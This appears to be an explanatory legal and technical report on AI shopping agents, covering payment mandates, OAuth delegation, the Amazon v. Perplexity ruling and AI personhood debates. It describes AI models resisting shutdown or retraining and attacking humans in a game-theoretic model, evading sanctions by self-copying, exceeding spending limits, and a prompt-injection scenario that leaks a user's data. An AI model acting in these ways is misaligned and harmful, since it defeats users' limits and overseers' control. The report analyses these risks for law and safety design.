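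British rules also require two separate proofs of identity for many online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint. If an AI agent can supply both, the check no longer shows that a person approved the payment. Otherwise, the customer has to approve each payment herself, and the agent saves her less time. Freshfields identifies authentication and liability for unauthorised payments as the two main topics in the government's 2026 consultation on payments by AI agents.

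The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, announced in March 2026 that it would consider whether such payments need new rules. Payment Expert (2026) called this the FCA's most concrete commitment on the subject so far. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July study of AI in consumer finance, concluded that fully autonomous AI is unlikely to fit well with current regulation. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects no change to the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable, but reports that within three to six months the FCA will review which activities it regulates.

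### Proving what the user agreed to

Online payment systems are mostly designed on the assumption that a human clicked "buy". In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for showing what a user allowed an AI agent to purchase. More than 60 firms supported it at launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

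AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the document. The signed documents are called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work when the user won't be present for the purchase. For the baker, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The baker asks for flour costing up to 5,000 dollars. Her AI agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, which set out her limits.
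2. A separate screen shows her the limits, and she signs. No language model may run this screen. The mandates contain the AI agent's public key, so that another program can't use them, and they should expire as soon as is practical.
3. The AI agent chooses some flour, and the seller sends it a signed checkout with the goods and the price.
4. The AI agent completes and signs "closed" mandates for this particular checkout. They include a code calculated from the checkout, which would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
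5. The seller compares the purchase with the baker's limits. The company that holds her payment details does the same for the payment, and releases the details only if the payment is within the limits.
6. The seller's payment processor confirms that the details are for this checkout and takes the payment. The seller and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If the baker is present, she sees the final price and approves the closed mandates herself. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what she allowed and what each company saw.

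Google designed AP2 on the assumption that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", so ordinary code, not a language model, has to do all the checking. This is a more cautious starting point than that of agency law, under which an agent owes its principal a duty of loyalty.

Under AP2, an AI agent isn't supposed to reuse an open mandate after a purchase has succeeded, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent may be the attacker. Other companies would have to keep track of used mandates to enforce it. AP2 also lets some mandates carry the signature of a trusted AI agent provider instead of the user's, and the evidence of consent is then only as reliable as the provider's records.

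A mandate also can't show that a purchase was sensible or made in the user's interest. If the AI agent pays 4,900 dollars for flour that costs 3,000 elsewhere because its deployer earns a commission, the payment still passes every check. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require such conflicts of interest to be disclosed to consumers, according to the payments firm Chargeflow (2026), but it is not yet law.

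Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay schemes both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that can be restricted to one AI agent. Visa also requires the company offering the payments to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce her limits and keep records. Companies can choose whether to follow Google's AP2 standard, but Visa can fine a company that breaks its rules. Mastercard also backs AP2, so merchants may end up using it together with Agent Pay. Goodwin warns that following a card network's rules doesn't protect a company from a user's claim that its AI agent exceeded her instructions. Chargeflow says that Visa had no separate dispute rules for purchases by AI agents as of November 2026.

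### Paying for the flour

Regulation E doesn't cover the baker's 50,000-dollar order if the money came from her business account, because it protects only consumers' accounts. If she had connected her personal debit card, she would probably still bear the loss, because she gave the AI agent access to it.

Suppose the AI agent paid by bank transfer from the business account. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code usually bind a business to a transfer, even an unauthorised one, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure it had agreed with the business. Her instruction to the AI agent to stop at 5,000 dollars wouldn't change that. But if she had agreed that limit in writing with her bank, the bank generally couldn't make the business pay for a transfer that ignored it.

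The 50-dollar cap on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use may apply to a business credit card, but the card company could argue that the AI agent had apparent authority, especially if the cardholder had paid for its earlier purchases. Consumers' right to dispute charges for goods they haven't accepted doesn't cover business purchases.

Under AP2, the company holding her payment details should have refused the payment, because 50,000 dollars is ten times the limit she signed. The seller should have refused the order for the same reason. If it shipped the flour anyway, it would have a weak claim that the agent had apparent authority.

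A refund from a bank or card company doesn't cancel a debt. If the flour contract binds the baker, the seller can still sue her for the price.

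## How do computer security systems identify and authorise an AI agent?

The baker's AI agent logged in to a wholesale site that bars bots. If it used her password, the site would have taken it for the baker, as a bank would. Computer security separates authentication, which is checking that an actor is who or what it claims to be, from authorisation, which is deciding what that actor may do. Both rely on credentials such as passwords and cryptographic keys. Neither depends on whether the actor is a legal person, so a payroll clerk, a backup program and a printer can all have accounts on the same network.

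### Users, services, workloads and devices

| Category | What it covers | Typical credential |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | An employee or customer | A password and a code from a phone |
| Service account | A program that runs with nobody logged in, such as a nightly backup | A stored password or key, which may never expire |
| Workload | One running copy of a program | A certificate that lasts for minutes or hours |
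| Device | A laptop, phone or card reader | A key in a chip inside the device |

Service accounts attract attackers because several programs may share one key, nobody logs in to notice odd behaviour, and the account often stays active after the project that needed it ends. Workload identity is meant to fix these problems. Under SPIFFE, an open standard, the system that starts a program checks which program it is and where it runs, then issues a short-lived certificate. The program uses the certificate to prove its identity to other programs, so its owner doesn't have to store a password.

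An AI agent could also have a workload identity, but the certificate would show only which software was running. One copy of a shopping agent might serve thousands of customers, so the wholesaler couldn't tell from the certificate whose account to charge. The baker's own login would identify the customer but not the software.

### How delegated access works

Websites had a version of this problem long before AI agents. In the 2000s, an app that wanted to import someone's contacts would often ask for her email password, which also let it read her mail. Engineers developed OAuth so that people could give a program limited access without giving it a password. Suppose the wholesaler supports OAuth and the baker wants her AI agent to order from it:

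1. The AI agent's software sends her to the wholesaler's own login page with a list of "scopes", the permissions it wants. Here they are to read prices and place orders.
2. She logs in on that page, so the software never sees her password, and she approves the request.
3. The wholesaler sends the software a one-time code. The software exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that carries those permissions and often expires within an hour or so.
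4. The AI agent attaches the token to each request. The wholesaler checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the request, so it would refuse an attempt to change her bank details.
5. She can revoke the access at any time. But unless the wholesaler checks for revoked tokens at every request, a token it has already issued may work until it expires.

OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an ID token that contains information about the human who logged in. Many "sign in with Google" buttons use it.

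The wholesaler issues the token, so it can refuse to deal with particular software. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, describes a "Triangle of Trust" in which each pair among the user, the AI agent and the service must establish trust separately. An AI agent that logs in with the baker's password skips the step between the agent and the service.

Scopes are usually broad. Permission to "place orders" doesn't limit an agent to buying flour or to spending 5,000 dollars. A 2023 extension to OAuth lets a program request permission as specific as making one payment of a stated amount, but only if the service supports the extension. Google's payment mandates serve a similar purpose for purchases.

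### Acting as the user or for the user

An AI agent often needs a second service to finish a job, such as a delivery company to collect flour. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, describes how a program can exchange one token for another in such cases and distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

With impersonation, which in this technical sense can be legitimate, the new token names only the baker, and the delivery company can't tell that a program is acting. With delegation, the token names the baker as its subject and the AI agent as the "actor", so the company's records can show both, as when someone signs "on behalf of" the baker.

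A delegation token can also list earlier actors, if one program passed the job to another. But RFC 8693 requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. The list is therefore much more useful for investigating an incident afterwards than for preventing one.

### Why AI agents strain the system

*AI Identity* argues that unmodified OAuth pushes AI agents towards two bad options. An agent can reuse its user's token, which is impersonation, or use a broad API key, a secret string that stays the same until someone changes it. Either way, no one can tell from the records who did what. This is part of American cybersecurity agencies' concern about tracing an AI agent's decisions.

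Many shops don't offer OAuth for purchases, so an AI agent that buys things through a web browser tends to use the customer's logged-in session. The agent can then do almost anything on the site that the customer can, including changing her address or reading years of past orders. A human assistant with her password could do the same, but he would be slower and would probably hesitate.

AI agents also delegate work to other agents. The baker's agent might start one agent to compare prices and another to arrange delivery, and the second might hand part of its job to a delivery company's agent. Ideally, each would get fewer permissions than the agent that delegated to it. According to *AI Identity*, no standard ready for ordinary use lets every service in such a chain verify that the authority came from a particular human. An administrator can at least look through the logs when the chain stays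 within one company, but when it involves several companies, it's possible that nobody has all the logs.

The computer scientist Norm Hardy described another weakness in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that this permission was meant only for the statistics. Hardy called such a program a "confused deputy".

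AI agents can easily mistake material they read for instructions, because both arrive as text. In an attack called prompt injection, a thief might hide instructions on a web page to get an agent to reveal a card number. If a hidden instruction made the baker's AI agent send her order history to a stranger, the agent would present a valid token, and the service would let the history through after completing all its required checks.

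Hardy's solution ties each permission to the request that needs it, so a user who names a file must also supply the permission to write to it. An AI agent that only reads reviews could then work without access to the baker's orders. This works less well when one task requires both reading strangers' text and spending money, as shopping does.

### What the proposed remedies require

Most proposals extend OAuth and OpenID Connect. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, combines the user's ID token with a token describing the AI agent and a delegation token that links the two. The delegation token specifies what the AI agent may do and for how long. Users could also set a single policy for all their AI agents. The scheme requires identity providers to issue the new tokens and websites to accept them, but a shop that wants to keep AI agents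 out has little reason to accept them.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The paper favours delegation over impersonation and draws on existing and draft standards. One lets a program send an approval request to the user's phone, so the baker could confirm an unusual order while away from her desk. Another would let companies manage AI agents' accounts with the system they use to open and close staff accounts. Approval requests are only useful if they are few, since someone who gets forty a day will soon approve them without reading them.

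*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) adds attestation, which is evidence about which software is running. A wholesaler that had approved an AI agent could use attestation to detect an altered copy of it. Attestation wouldn't reveal a prompt injection, because a prompt injection doesn't change the software.

*AI Identity* also describes vaults, which hold passwords and keys and give the AI agent only a reference to them. The AI agent never sees the password, so it can't leak it, but it can still misuse the account because the vault supplies the password for any request that the vault's rules allow.

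The US government has so far mostly asked questions. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a possible project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could work for AI agents. NIST asked what new problems AI agents bring compared with other software, how to audit what they do, and how to prevent prompt injection or limit its effects. The concept paper doesn't require companies to do anything. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A separate request for information, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, will inform guidelines on securing AI agents.

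Delegation tokens would make the baker's case easier to investigate. The wholesaler could see that an AI agent had logged in, whose it was and what the baker had allowed it to do, and could refuse it access. Such tokens would help less against a confused deputy, because all of its tokens are valid, though they could limit what it can do. A site run by a stranger would also need to check the AI agent's identity, which requires an identifier that works outside one company's systems.

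### Permission in law

A valid token shows that a service granted an AI agent access, but the AI agent may still lack legal permission. For example, a token for placing orders would technically authorise the 50,000-dollar flour order, even though the AI agent had no actual authority to place it. A site's terms can also forbid what its login page allows, as the wholesaler's did.

The main American statute on breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. It is a criminal statute, but victims can also sue if they lost at least $5,000. Congress never defined "authorisation", and courts have gradually narrowed the statute.

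In *Van Buren* (2021), a police officer had searched a database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the statute, because he was entitled to use the database for his work. Using it for a bad purpose wasn't enough, and he would have had to enter a part of the system that was off limits to him. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying data from public web pages isn't access without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a lower court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban.

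The closest precedent to shopping agents is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook with users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing after the letter. It compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission.

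### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Assistant, an optional feature of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, was the AI agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity that this wasn't allowed. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity also declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

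On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises her view that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whatever the customers had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit paused her order about a week later.

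At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters story on Stockopedia. His suggestion resembles the safe deposit box analogy. Another judge on the panel, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction on different grounds. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the court understood the Assistant to work. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser on the customer's own computer then contacts Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, the court held that the customer, and probably not Perplexity, had "accessed"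 Amazon's computers.

The Assistant couldn't be the one accessing Amazon either, because the statute applies to "whoever" gains access and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also relied on the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals for using an AI agent.

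The court decided that Perplexity hadn't entered the site and so needed nobody's permission under the CFAA. It therefore never decided whether a customer's consent overrides a site owner's objection, and *Power Ventures* still applies to a company that does enter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, thinks the result is right as a technical matter because users operate the tool. That is a fair description of the network traffic, but it is less convincing about who is in control, because the customer may have typed only "buy more flour" while Perplexity's servers chose every click.

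The ruling also depends heavily on product design. Some AI agents use a browser on the deployer's servers, and those servers contact the shop directly. Ropes & Gray expects that this design might lead to a different result. Customers would hardly notice the difference between the two designs. Companies now have a legal reason to run AI agents on customers' own computers, although this could be less safe for customers because a confused deputy may be able to reach their private files and other logged-in accounts.

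The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees another difficulty. The court didn't say how much a software company can help its users before the company itself is accessing the site.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has gone back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the reasoning of the August ruling won't help Perplexity much.

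Amazon now relies more on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The appeals court had noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. In September Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers who tried to use it that using an unauthorised AI agent breaks the conditions they agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them, which sounds much like a vault. That protects the customer's password but doesn't let Amazon choose which AI agents it deals with.

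British law may be stricter for companies in Perplexity's position. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain or enable access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Perplexity's servers instruct the customer's browser, so it might not matter which machine contacts the shop. A court would still have to decide whether the customer's consent was enough to authorise the access.

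### The baker's login

Suppose the baker already has an account with the wholesaler and her AI agent runs in the browser on her own computer. If she told it to buy from that site, the August ruling suggests she, not the deployer, accessed the site. She probably hasn't broken the CFAA, because the password is hers and the Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that breaking a site's terms isn't enough on its own. The wholesaler would also struggle to show $5,000 of loss from one login. It could close her account or sue her for breach of contract, but it might not recover much.

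If the baker asked only for flour and the AI agent picked the site itself, it is harder to say that she intentionally accessed anything. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, by contrast, the customers had sent the Assistant to Amazon. It is possible that nobody broke the statute in the baker's case, because she may not have known about the login, the deployer's servers never contacted the wholesaler, and the AI agent isn't a person under the statute.

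The deployer faces more legal risk if the AI agent runs on the deployer's servers. The deployer would then be in much the same position as Power, and a letter from the wholesaler telling it to stop would probably make any later login unlawful, even with the baker's permission. But the wholesaler can send that letter only if it knows which company to write to, and a login with the baker's own password doesn't reveal that.

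## Should an AI agent be a legal person in its own right?

If the rival flour supplier can't find the baker or the deployer, it has nobody to sue. One proposed solution is to make the AI agent itself a legal person, so that the rival could sue the agent.

People argue for making AI agents legal persons on moral grounds, such as that an AI system might suffer, or on practical grounds, such as easier trade and compensation. These match Chesterman's inherent and instrumental reasons. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) connects each ground to a different kind of personhood. An AI of "ultimate value" could be a purely passive legal person, with protections like an infant's. Any other AI could be a legal person only because of what it can do, such as make contracts.

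The moral case for making current AI systems legal persons is weak. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), none is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But in a survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some "inner experience" within a decade. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that even a conscious AI might have the wrong kind of consciousness, because they tie human personhood to a single subject whose experiences continue over time, while one model can run as many copies at once. The practical arguments don't depend on consciousness, and Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, also separate rights for AI agents from sentience.

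### From trustees to electronic persons

In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, a person who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI that broke its duties couldn't compensate anyone. Solum replied that it could be insured, as human trustees often are. Another objection was that it would lack the judgment to deal with events nobody had foreseen when setting up the trust. The objection about judgment is much weaker now that AI has improved, but the objection about compensation is as strong as ever, because an AI agent still owns nothing and someone else would have to pay the premiums.

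In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider several options for robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status. Under that status, the most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The resolution wasn't binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against it in 2018, and an expert group advising the Commission concluded the next year that it was unnecessary. In October 2020 Parliament reversed its position and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since relied on product liability. The idea returned in June 2026, when President Javier Milei of Argentina wrote in the Financial Times about "non-human corporations" (Brakel 2026,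 *Should AIs be people too?*). His version works through company law.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

The most developed practical argument concerns systems far more powerful than a shopping agent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that humans don't share. Under current law, the company that built such a system would own it. The company would want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals only partly matched its own, and the system would want to prevent that. The paper models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

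One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for torts. A contract not to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Ordinary trade between humans and AI systems could still change each side's incentives. In the proposal's model, a single exchange gives each side a payoff of only 3, but the two sides can keep trading until one attacks.

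| | The AI attacks | The AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Each side gets 1,000. | Humans get 5,000 and the AI gets 0. |
| **Humans trade** | Humans get 0 and the AI gets 5,000. | Each side eventually gets more than 5,000. |

After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns. It also needs tort rights, because if the other side may lawfully destroy it, that side's offers are more like threats than bargains.

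The numbers are invented, and the result depends on both sides caring a great deal about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein say that if the sides valued later trades less, cooperation would generally need more rounds to become the better choice. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even endless trade would add up to only 3,000, and attacking would yield more. A one-in-a-thousand chance of trade ending in each round has the same effect. The rights would therefore have to make an AI system confident that humans would keep trading with it for a very long time, unless the gains from each exchange grew quickly.

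Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and argue that granting the rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays Betty 300 dollars to do them instead, because she can earn 500 dollars from legal work in that time. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better. But an AI short of energy might not, because humans need energy too and it would do better to take their power supply.

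Rights could also make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to buy computing power or weapons until it had nothing to fear from humans. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on not doing so, and would withhold any right to privacy, self-improvement or unsupervised copying. They add that rights would at worst delay a conflict, because an AI without rights would have attacked anyway. That follows from their model, but they assume that developers can't make a powerful system accept human control. If developers can, granting these rights would still be risky and would bring much less benefit.

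The argument does not support making the baker's AI agent a legal person. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make little difference for systems that humans can easily control, and a shopping agent has no projects of its own to spend money on.

### When nobody owns the agent

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* addresses the more immediate case of an AI agent that causes harm when no owner can be found. It proposes giving each kind of AI only the rights and duties that solve a particular problem. An ownerless agent needs a name under which claimants can sue it and assets that a court can seize, but not a vote. An AI that was trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and that her family has consulted for decades might instead need protections like those of the Whanganui River.

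A simpler rule would require every AI agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues think this would often fail, because the sponsor may die while the agent keeps paying its own server bills, or may hide behind shell companies. For agents with a known owner, they suggest registered capital or insurance as a modern version of the Roman slave's fund.

They also recognise that a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and return under a new name, much as dishonest business owners abandon a company's debts and start again with a "phoenix company". The agent would therefore need an identity that is expensive to replace, perhaps because it would lose a deposit by abandoning that identity.

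In an abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she says, non-human persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". She tests five liability doctrines, from agency law to strict liability, on AI agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and finds that each fails because there is nobody to bear responsibility. Personhood alone, she says, would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". A claimant could name the AI agent in the caption (the heading of a lawsuit) but would have nobody to question, no money to collect and no way to stop the agent.

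This is a strong objection to personhood alone, but Leibo and colleagues propose attaching assets to it. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) addresses a similar challenge from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. If the law required AI agents to hold capital, they would at least have money to lose.

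It is less clear who would make an ownerless agent put up the capital. An agent that avoids the law won't volunteer a deposit, so banks, server companies and shops would have to refuse to deal with agents that hadn't made one. If they would do that, they could just as easily demand the name of a responsible human, which is closer to what Rajagopalan wants. Personhood would then be useful mainly for an agent whose sponsor had died or disappeared. Even then, an insurance policy that stayed in force could pay the victim without the agent being a legal person.

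### The liability shield

In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant responded to the European Parliament's resolution. They feared that people would use electronic persons to avoid paying for harm they had caused. Their main example was the International Tin Council, through which governments tried to control the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that only the Council was liable.

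American courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" and make a company's owners pay its debts, but they rarely do. Bryson and her co-authors also noted that an AI agent might have no owner who could be made to pay, and that money can leave an agent's account as easily as it enters.

A legislature could avoid the first problem by stating that personhood for an AI agent doesn't reduce anyone else's liability. The tin creditors lost because there was no such rule. A deployer can already put a risky AI agent into a subsidiary with few assets, so electronic personhood wouldn't create the temptation to hide behind a legal person. Locked deposits or insurance could partly solve the problem of money leaving the account.

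If other people remained liable, legal personhood for AI agents would give victims an additional defendant and leave them no worse off, but it might not help them much either. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, points out that developers will have more money than any fund they set aside for an AI, so victims would do better to sue the developers directly. Some supporters of personhood want to limit developers' liability to encourage innovation. Kalantry replies that AI companies already innovate rapidly with enormous funding, and that protection from lawsuits would encourage them to release products without proper checks.

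AI companies already invoke free speech rights when they are sued over their chatbots. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes the Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide, in which Character.AI argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. OpenAI also pleaded free speech after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide. Neither defence required the chatbot to have rights, so refusing AI personhood won't end this tactic, but giving chatbots their own right to free speech would make it easier.

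Scholars disagree about whether rights for AI would give companies more power. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compares these rights to corporate rights, which have mostly helped businesses at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Su and Teo suggest that rights for AI agents could counter the power of the companies that control them. The answer depends largely on who can enforce the rights. If the developer sues in the AI agent's name, Pasquale's comparison fits better.

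### Would one right lead to others?

Hoel and Aguirre believe that granting AI almost any right would lead to more rights until humans lost power. Hoel (2026) gives several reasons in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*. People find it much easier to see an AI as human than to see a company that way, and an AI can argue for its own rights. It can also copy itself, so if AI systems could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to control all AI systems. They also recommend designing AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying it personhood wouldn't wrong anyone.

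The best reply is that a legal person can have some rights without having others. Companies have been legal persons for centuries but can't vote. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies, even though those companies have no American free speech rights when they operate abroad.

The history of juristic persons gives some support to both sides. American companies have gained constitutional rights through court decisions since the 1880s, and a legislature can't remove those rights with an ordinary statute. Any American state that makes an AI agent a person for a limited purpose runs a real risk that courts will give it such rights too. But in India's 2018 temple case, the one justice who considered whether a deity has constitutional rights refused to grant them. Whether one right leads to another seems to depend a good deal on a country's courts and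 constitution.

Hoel also argues that rights inherently mean a loss of control. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, disagree, even for a future AI with the full rights of a natural person. American law often balances one person's rights against other people's safety, so they conclude that it would allow a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation where safety required one. The developers would have to save the system's data so that they could restart it, and someone would have to review the decision regularly. Permanently deleting the system would be harder to justify.

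This answers the claim that an off-switch would be illegal. But a company that must justify a shutdown to a reviewer may still act more slowly than one that simply owns the software, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. A rule that allowed immediate suspension, with review afterwards, would largely solve this problem.

### State laws that deny personhood

Some American states have already decided against AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four with bans in November 2026.

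| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | The legislature passed SB 837 in April 2026. |
| Oklahoma | The House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and a Senate committee had approved it by 20 April. |
| Ohio | HB 469 was pending in mid-2026 and will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the year. |
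| Missouri, South Carolina and Washington | Bills were pending in mid-2026. |
| Kentucky | A legislator announced a bill in September 2026. |

The Tennessee entry and the April vote in Oklahoma come from Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Kentucky bill would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

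Several of these measures began as a response to legal rights for rivers. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later a state legislator introduced a bill against personhood for non-human things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review reports that the bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy their list of 11 categories from Utah's law.

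The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems "the status of person or any form of legal personhood". It would also declare them non-sentient, prevent them from owning property or marrying, and void any attempt to hold them liable.

Such laws don't invalidate contracts that an AI agent makes for its user, because those contracts belong to the user. Nor do they necessarily stop an AI agent from running a company. Kalantry quotes an exception in Idaho's law for companies and other legal entities that the state recognised "prior to July 1, 2022". The exception probably protects ordinary kinds of company, whoever or whatever makes their decisions, but perhaps not a new kind designed for AI. Ohio's bill would partly prevent AI systems from running companies by voiding their appointment as officers, directors or managers.

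Refusing personhood doesn't settle who pays, either. Ohio's bill would hold the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, and its definition of owner covers both the deployer and the developer. Read literally, this could make the baker pay the rival for the false claim even if she was careful. But the bill also states that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would hardly matter if owners and users were liable without fault. The bill's liability provisions could affect the baker far more than the part on personhood.

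Legislators give different reasons for these laws. Oklahoma's sponsor wants to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto the AI, which is the liability-shield argument. Ohio's sponsor cited the belief that God made humans in his image. Kalantry finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah base personhood on being genetically human. Companies fail that test, yet both states treat them as persons. Kalantry also opposes personhood for current AI, but her reason is that it would harm the public.

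The Regulatory Review's article calls the laws premature because none of them expires or requires a scientific review. It suggests letting them lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring legislators to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, argues for acting early. He expects existing legal trends to lead towards some kind of AI personhood, because courts reason by analogy and could start from the rights of companies.

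The article overstates how final the laws are, because a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. They mainly prevent a state's courts from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. Still, temporary political decisions can have lasting effects. In 1996 Congress barred a federal health agency from using its funds to promote gun control, and the article reports that money for research on gun violence fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years.

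A scientific review would help legislators assess only the moral case for personhood. If AI agents without owners became common, legislators might also see a practical case for letting courts name such an agent as a defendant and seize its account, whether or not it was conscious. An expiry date would make them reconsider both cases.

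## Could a company run by an AI agent answer for what the agent does?

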